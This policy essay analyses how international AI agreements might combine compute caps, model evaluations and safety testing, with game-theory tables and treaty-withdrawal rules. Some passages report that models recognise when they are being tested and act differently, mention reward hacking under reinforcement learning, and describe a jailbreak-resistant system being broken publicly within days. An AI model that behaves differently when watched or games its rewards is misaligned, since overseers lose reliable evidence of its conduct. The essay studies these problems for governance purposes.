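| Safety testing | Further training or release of models that miss the standard | Auditors with access to models and records | Auditors learn secrets, so companies and states keep them out |

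### How a compute cap wears out

Outsiders can check a compute limit more easily than evaluations or safety testing, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings and electricity. The number of operations in a training run is roughly the number of chips times their speed times how long they run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and to forbid clusters of more than sixteen H100 chips outside monitored buildings. An H100, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen of them running without a break would take about two years to reach the limit.

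Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimate that the number needed falls about sixfold a year. Suppose today's best model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations. At that rate, a developer who obeyed a fixed cap of 10²⁴ could match it in about two years and two months. To hold capability steady, governments would have to cut the cap to a sixth of its level every year. They would also have to agree on where to start. Scholefield and colleagues list existing proposals for treaty thresholds that range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Some call for governments to review the threshold once a year, and others every couple of months.

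In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that some took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on a threshold of 10²⁶ had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, and that the company had recommended 10²⁵ instead since June.

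The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure that most of its models were below 10²⁶ "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Someone pointed out in reply that the disclosure covered only most of the models, so the strongest may have used more. It weakens the case for a threshold of 10²⁶ more than for one of 10²⁴, though it doesn't reveal how far below 10²⁶ the models were.

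Limiting one ingredient of AI also encourages developers to use more of another. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and carry out tasks. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but pointed out that the measure misses everything a model learns during reinforcement learning.

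Kaplan's figures appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A lower loss means a stronger pretrained model. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that the limit could push developers towards reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score rather than do the task as intended. In Anthropic's automated audits, models with more pretraining misbehaved slightly less, although they may have been better at recognising that they were being audited. A cap by itself could therefore lead to smaller models that behave worse.

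Another approach is to limit only the computing that companies use to make models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, expect companies to relabel their work to escape such a limit, and would therefore rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. Counting everything a company does would be the hardest definition to evade, but it would also restrict safety research.

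### What a test result can prove

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of an evaluation in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The testers measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate. If 10% succeed without the model and 25% with it, the model has clearly helped, but whether that justifies halting it is a matter of judgement. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model can answer biology questions correctly, for example, without being able to guide a beginner through building a weapon. Small changes in a question's wording can also change a model's score considerably.

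A newer difficulty is that models often recognise when someone is testing them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Noticing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own reviewers found signs of such a change in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The company gave little indication of whether this made the model look better or worse.

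OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In 57–84% of test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 5–24% of real cases. Their results depended most on what they thought the test measured. Attempts that guessed correctly succeeded 61% of the time, while those that mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 23% of the time.

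Errors of this size would make a pass mark hard to enforce. A model that respects warnings 95% of the time in real use might score anywhere from 58% to 85%, and so fail a standard set at 90%. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the results were still useful for ranking them. An agreement to share comparisons therefore has firmer scientific support than one that halts every model below a given score.

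### What safety testing exposes

A safety testing obligation affects a company most directly because it can delay a product. If the obligation applies only at release, a company can use an untested model internally for months, and an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would not be covered. Proposals also differ on who bears the burden of proof. Righetti wants tests convincing enough to persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, whereas Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues also review, want developers to show that it is safe. Today's tests are so weak that whoever bears the burden will usually fail to meet it.

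Auditors can't judge a model properly without seeing how the company trained it, and companies guard this closely. Most keep even the total computing used to train a model secret, as McCandlish acknowledged when he published Anthropic's figures, although this put the company at some disadvantage. METR studied from inside Anthropic how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. METR is American, and Anthropic had invited it in. A Chinese inspector would see less, and so would an American inspector at a Chinese company. This transparency–security trade-off is probably worse for safety testing than for compute limits or evaluations, because auditors need to see the methods that rivals most want to copy.

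### The case for one agreement

Each duty can cover a gap in the others. A cap shows regulators which developers to examine first. Evaluations can catch a very capable model made with little computing, and a testing standard determines what its developer must do next. Pachocki has already proposed a linked pledge that ties a cap to a test. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan would go further and combine benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors on site, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

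Tying these duties together helps more when they fail in different cases. Suppose a compute cap misses 20% of dangerous models and evaluations also miss 20%. If the misses are independent, 4% of dangerous models get past both, but if both miss the same models, 20% do. Some overlap is likely, because better training methods can produce models that need little compute and are also good at recognising tests.

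A formal link can also weaken enforcement when two agreements are each useless without the other, because it can encourage a state to break both, as the earlier example showed. If compute caps and evaluations are each worthless without the other, that is a good reason to adopt both, but a poor reason to let a breach of one cancel the other.

Bundling may also work because states value the duties differently. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American releases. If American companies held each new model back for another six months of testing, Chinese companies would also learn from it about six months later, so the gap would hardly change. Limits on computing would reduce the American lead, though probably not eliminate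 it. A government could therefore accept testing fairly readily and still bargain hard over a compute cap. But this also weakens the argument for a package, because a country that loses little by testing alone doesn't need a rival's promise first. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without China's agreement.

A third argument is that linking the duties could cut costs, because one set of inspectors can check several of them. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company's outside evaluators will also monitor measures such as the share of its computing that goes to each use. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, inspectors in data centres would check both whether chips were training models and whether medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

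Combining the inspections, however, would make them more intrusive than a check on compute alone. An inspector can estimate how much computation was done from chip counts, power use and logs, without seeing a model. Evaluating the model means running it, and checking a testing standard may mean reading training records. A government that would accept compute inspections alone might refuse all three as a package. Using separate teams that could not share what they learned would expose less, but would lose most of the savings from combining the inspections.

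### The case against one agreement

Every added duty gives governments another reason to refuse. Suppose two governments each have an independent 80% chance of accepting any one duty. Both would accept a single duty 64% of the time, but all three duties only 26% of the time. Adding governments also makes agreement harder, as with the test ban, whose drafters gave 44 states a veto. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits the Montreal Protocol's success partly to its clear scope. It warns that adding general AI topics to the summits on advanced AI could entangle them in wider disputes, like those over social media.

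The arithmetic assumes that governments judge each duty separately, but packages are meant to let a government accept a duty it dislikes because another compensates for it. The Montreal Protocol is also a poor example of an agreement with few obligations, since it combined limits on chemicals with trade restrictions and later added a fund. Its scope was clear because of the subject it covered. An AI agreement could likewise cover only the training of the most advanced models and still place several duties on their developers.

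If the measures are tied together, a government may also reject a compute cap it could have verified because it cannot tell whether its rival is keeping the testing standard. The submarine articles held up the gas ban of 1922 in much the same way. More duties also mean more disputes after signing. Suppose each duty independently has a 5% chance each year of causing a serious accusation, and any such accusation ends the whole agreement. A treaty with one duty would have a 77% chance of lasting five years, while a treaty with three would have a 46% chance.

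Negotiators can reduce this danger by giving the duties different legal weight. The compute cap could be binding and open to inspection while the parties only report on testing, and the agreement could specify which duties parties may suspend after which breaches. But this loses some of the benefit of linking the duties, because a duty that parties only report on will do little to make up for the cap's faults.

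A package also takes longer to negotiate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans, doubles about every 3.6 months. Negotiators spent 32 months on the nuclear test ban, which banned one activity. At the current pace, task length would grow almost 500-fold in that time. METR's study of Anthropic estimated that capabilities were already advancing about twice as fast as in the year and a half before October 2025.

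This pace makes simple agreements obsolete too. A cap that governments signed quickly and could not change would lose most of its force within two years. The speed of AI is therefore a reason to create a body that can revise the limits, and not necessarily to have few of them. Evaluation agreements are the quickest to conclude, at least among friendly countries. Britain's AISI announced agreements on shared work with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and with Germany in June, neither of which limits what a developer may build.

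Finally, a larger package offers more pretexts for refusing. A government that wants no limits at all can praise the cap and object that the testing standard is immature, or that the rival must do something about chips first. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes how this can happen without bad faith. People in Washington told her that the United States would be more comfortable slowing down if it were further ahead, but none could say how far would be enough. Narrow bans leave pretexts too, judging by India's and China's complaints about what nuclear agreements omit. Conditions that anyone can check, such as "a lead of twelve months on an agreed index" rather than "a comfortable lead", help more than short treaties do.

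### A leader and a follower

The arguments so far leave out what the two sides could trade. Suppose a leading state and a following state value four commitments as follows. "Chip access" means the leader sells the follower advanced chips it now withholds.

| Commitment | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | +3 | −5 |
| Evaluations | +1 | +1 |
| Safety testing | −1 | +1 |
| Chip access | −2 | +6 |

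Only some combinations of compute limits, evaluations and safety testing work. The leader likes a compute cap because it reduces the danger and preserves its lead, but the follower loses its chance to catch up. Safety testing delays the leader's products, which would have reached the market first.

| Package | Leader | Follower | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, evaluations and testing | +3 | −3 | Follower refuses |
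| The same, with chip access | +1 | +3 | Both accept |
| The same, but nobody can verify the cap | −2 | +3 or more | Leader refuses |
| Evaluations alone | +1 | +1 | Both accept |
| Cap, testing and chip access, once evaluations are in force | 0 | +2 | Leader has no reason to accept |
| Cap and chip access alone | +1 | +1 | Both accept |

Tying the compute cap, evaluations and safety testing together does not produce an agreement, because the follower loses 5 from the cap and gains only 2 from evaluations and testing. Adding chip access changes the result because the follower gains much more from it than the leader loses by granting it. An agreement made up only of restraints can fail even when each side likes some of them, and adding a fourth restraint would not necessarily help.

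The cap hurts the follower more than it helps the leader, so between these two states it serves mainly as what the follower gives in exchange for the chips. The figures leave out the rest of the world, which would also benefit from safer AI and might reasonably contribute to the price.

The deal also depends heavily on verification. If the leader believes the cap will hold with probability v, the package is worth 3v + 1 − 1 − 2, or 3v − 2, to it, which is above zero only if v is more than two-thirds. Even if the cap were certain to hold, the leader would refuse if it valued the loss from selling the chips at more than 3. Amodei and others who want to slow down also want tighter chip controls, so some of the people most likely to support a cap in Washington may already put the loss above 3.

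Agreeing on evaluations first gives each side a gain of 1, but it removes the leader's only clear gain from the package, and the rest is worth exactly 0 to the leader. A small change in the terms solves this. If the follower accepts a tenth less chip access, the rest is worth 0.2 to the leader and 1.4 to the follower. So in this example, agreeing on the easy part first makes the rest harder to conclude, but still possible if the terms can be changed.

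Evaluations could also change how much each government values the duties. If the results frightened the follower so much that it valued the cap at -1 instead of -5, the three safety duties together would be worth +3 to the leader and +1 to the follower, and the leader would not have to sell any chips. Reassuring results could do the opposite by making the cap worth less to the leader. Both governments are guessing at the value of a cap until they know what the models can do, which is a good reason to start with evaluations even though they weaken the leader's incentive to accept the rest.

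### A full package, a chip-only pause and a core with options

Scher and colleagues propose the most complete package. It would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Governments would find existing chips and track new ones. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because a cap does not slow such research. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain in efficiency each year, half the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council and could later admit other states to it.

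Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so their package relies less on evaluations and sets the compute cap low enough that governments don't need to know. Two well-known 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took four to five times as many operations as the draft would allow. Instead of running intrusive tests on models, governments would have to check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and compliance would still be hard to verify.

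Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all of this at once. They describe six stages, which they call a hypothetical path and not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on powerful systems every year, and notify each other of large training runs.
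3. They negotiate the cap and the chip controls and try out ways of verifying them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world puts their solutions into practice and develops superintelligence.

The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, which suggests that governments can take the easier steps without planning the harder ones. The first two stages don't oblige either country to go on to the third. In the example, the leader would be in much the same position after agreeing on evaluations. Scher and colleagues also expect different parts to end up in different agreements, as happened with nuclear weapons, where the inspection body, the non-proliferation treaty and the treaties that cut arsenals all have separate legal texts.

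Three Berkeley professors propose a much narrower plan, a "hardwired pause", in an October 2026 article in Mint, an Indian business newspaper. Governments would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories could still make chips that only run approved models, for example by building one model's design and weights into the circuits. As these replaced the older chips, companies could keep selling AI services but could not train new frontier models. Scientists could use training chips for declared research in internationally governed facilities.

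The main advantage is that checking compliance would require less trust. Inspectors could watch a few factories and the few firms that supply them, without having to read a company's training records. ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines each fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML depends on one German company for their mirrors. The professors also expect the fear of losing the agreement's future benefits to deter cheating.

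The plan involves more than a single obligation. Someone has to decide which models to approve, which requires evaluations and some kind of standard. An error would be hard to correct once factories have built the model into millions of chips. The professors acknowledge that the approved developers could become monopolists. Governments would also need a thorough count of existing training chips, which is the same difficult search that Scher and colleagues propose.

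Better training methods would also weaken the plan over time. If a forbidden training run needs 200,000 chips today and efficiency improves threefold a year, the same run would need about 820 chips after five years. At sixfold a year, it would need only about 26. The professors say a pause could last a decade or more, depending on such gains. Progress would probably slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments, but the article proposes no limit on research, so the length of the pause would depend on that slowdown.

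A third design has a core agreement and optional protocols, as in the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. States would join the core agreement, which would set up the inspectors and require evaluations, then choose which other duties to accept. The outcome depends on which duties the drafters put in each protocol. In the example, if the cap and chip access were separate protocols, the follower would join only the second and the leader only the first, and neither would get what it wanted. If one protocol contained both, each state would gain 1 from it and 1 from the core.

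| Design for the example | Leader | Follower | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one treaty | +1 | +3 | Nothing |
| Core of evaluations, and one protocol for the cap and chips | +2 | +2 | Safety testing |
| Core of evaluations, and a separate protocol for each duty | +1 | +1 | The cap, safety testing and chip access |

The second row is the best result for the leader and still benefits the follower, but it leaves out safety testing, which would hurt the leader as much as it would help the follower. Third countries might want testing more than either of them does, since they would use the models without a say in how companies build them. They would need to offer the leader something in return, such as access to their markets. Splitting the subjects also makes it easier for a state to accept the popular parts and stay out of the rest or leave them later.

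### What happens when one part ends

Negotiators tend to think about how an agreement starts, but a package also has to keep working if it loses a part. Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which loosens a limit, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveys specifies an achievement that would end it. They mostly cover states that want to leave before the goal is reached. This approach suited bans that states hoped would be permanent, but most people who propose a compute cap want it to last only until AI is safe enough.

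In the example, the effect of losing a part depends on which part it is.

| What ends | Leader's gain from the rest | Follower's gain from the rest | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | −2 | +8 | Leader stops selling chips |
| Chip access | +3 | −3 | Follower abandons the cap |
| Evaluations | 0 | +2 | Leader has no reason to stay |
| Safety testing | +2 | +2 | The rest continues |

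The cap and chip access should therefore end together, while losing safety testing alone would not make either state want to leave. Loosening the cap can also make the leader want to leave. If the cap loses more than a third of its original value to the leader, the whole package becomes a net loss for that state. If the parties raise the limit in steps, they would have to adjust chip sales at each step, or the leader will leave before the limit is gone. The follower would keep the chips it had already received.

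Finke would set the first term at five years. If the parties could not then agree on the conditions that a new organisation had drawn up for relaxing the limits, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers who expect the cap to lapse could spend the last year preparing to train larger models. The date would matter more in a package, because the follower could stockpile the chips it buys for use when the cap ends.

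The conditions for relaxing a cap would probably depend on evaluations, whereas governments can run evaluations without a cap. If the evaluation part of a package broke down, governments would have no agreed way of deciding when developers could safely go further, and the cap would either stay for good or end by a political vote. The evidence on tests suggests caution about relying on them to relax a cap. Finke describes an attempt to build a system that would not produce harmful output even when people tried to make it do so. After about 3,000 hours of testing, no tester had defeated it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened it to the public, several people did so within five days. Governments that had relaxed a cap because of the first result would have had to reverse that decision in less than a week.

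Finke also considers relaxing the limits only if no AI accidents occur. This condition is easy to check, but anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. A council of experts could judge more accurately, but governments might see its rulings as a loss of sovereignty and refuse to join. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, then ease of verification. That order makes sense if governments already believe AI could be as dangerous as nuclear war. Trump's remarks about winning do not suggest that the US government believes this, so sovereignty would probably come first in practice.

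The proposals differ on how easily a state should be able to leave. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice. The departing state would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and the remaining members could still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence. Finke recommends four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so a member could still respond if an outsider started building one. With a year's notice, the outsider might overtake the member before it was free to respond.

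Scher and colleagues' rule makes it much harder to cheat by leaving, but a government that would have to give up its chips when it left may decide not to join, or may cheat secretly instead of leaving. Finke's rule makes joining easier but gives the others only four months to react to a withdrawal. The choice between these rules matters more in a package. Withdrawal normally covers the whole treaty, so a state that left only to escape the compute cap would also end its evaluations and inspections, and the others could no longer monitor its models just as it began training larger ones. Drafters could prevent this by letting states withdraw from the cap alone, with evaluations continuing for a fixed period afterwards.

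If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to leave only if the parties meant to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state could also invoke Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely case would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But Article 62 applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who had discussed this danger at length would find it hard to argue that they had not foreseen it.
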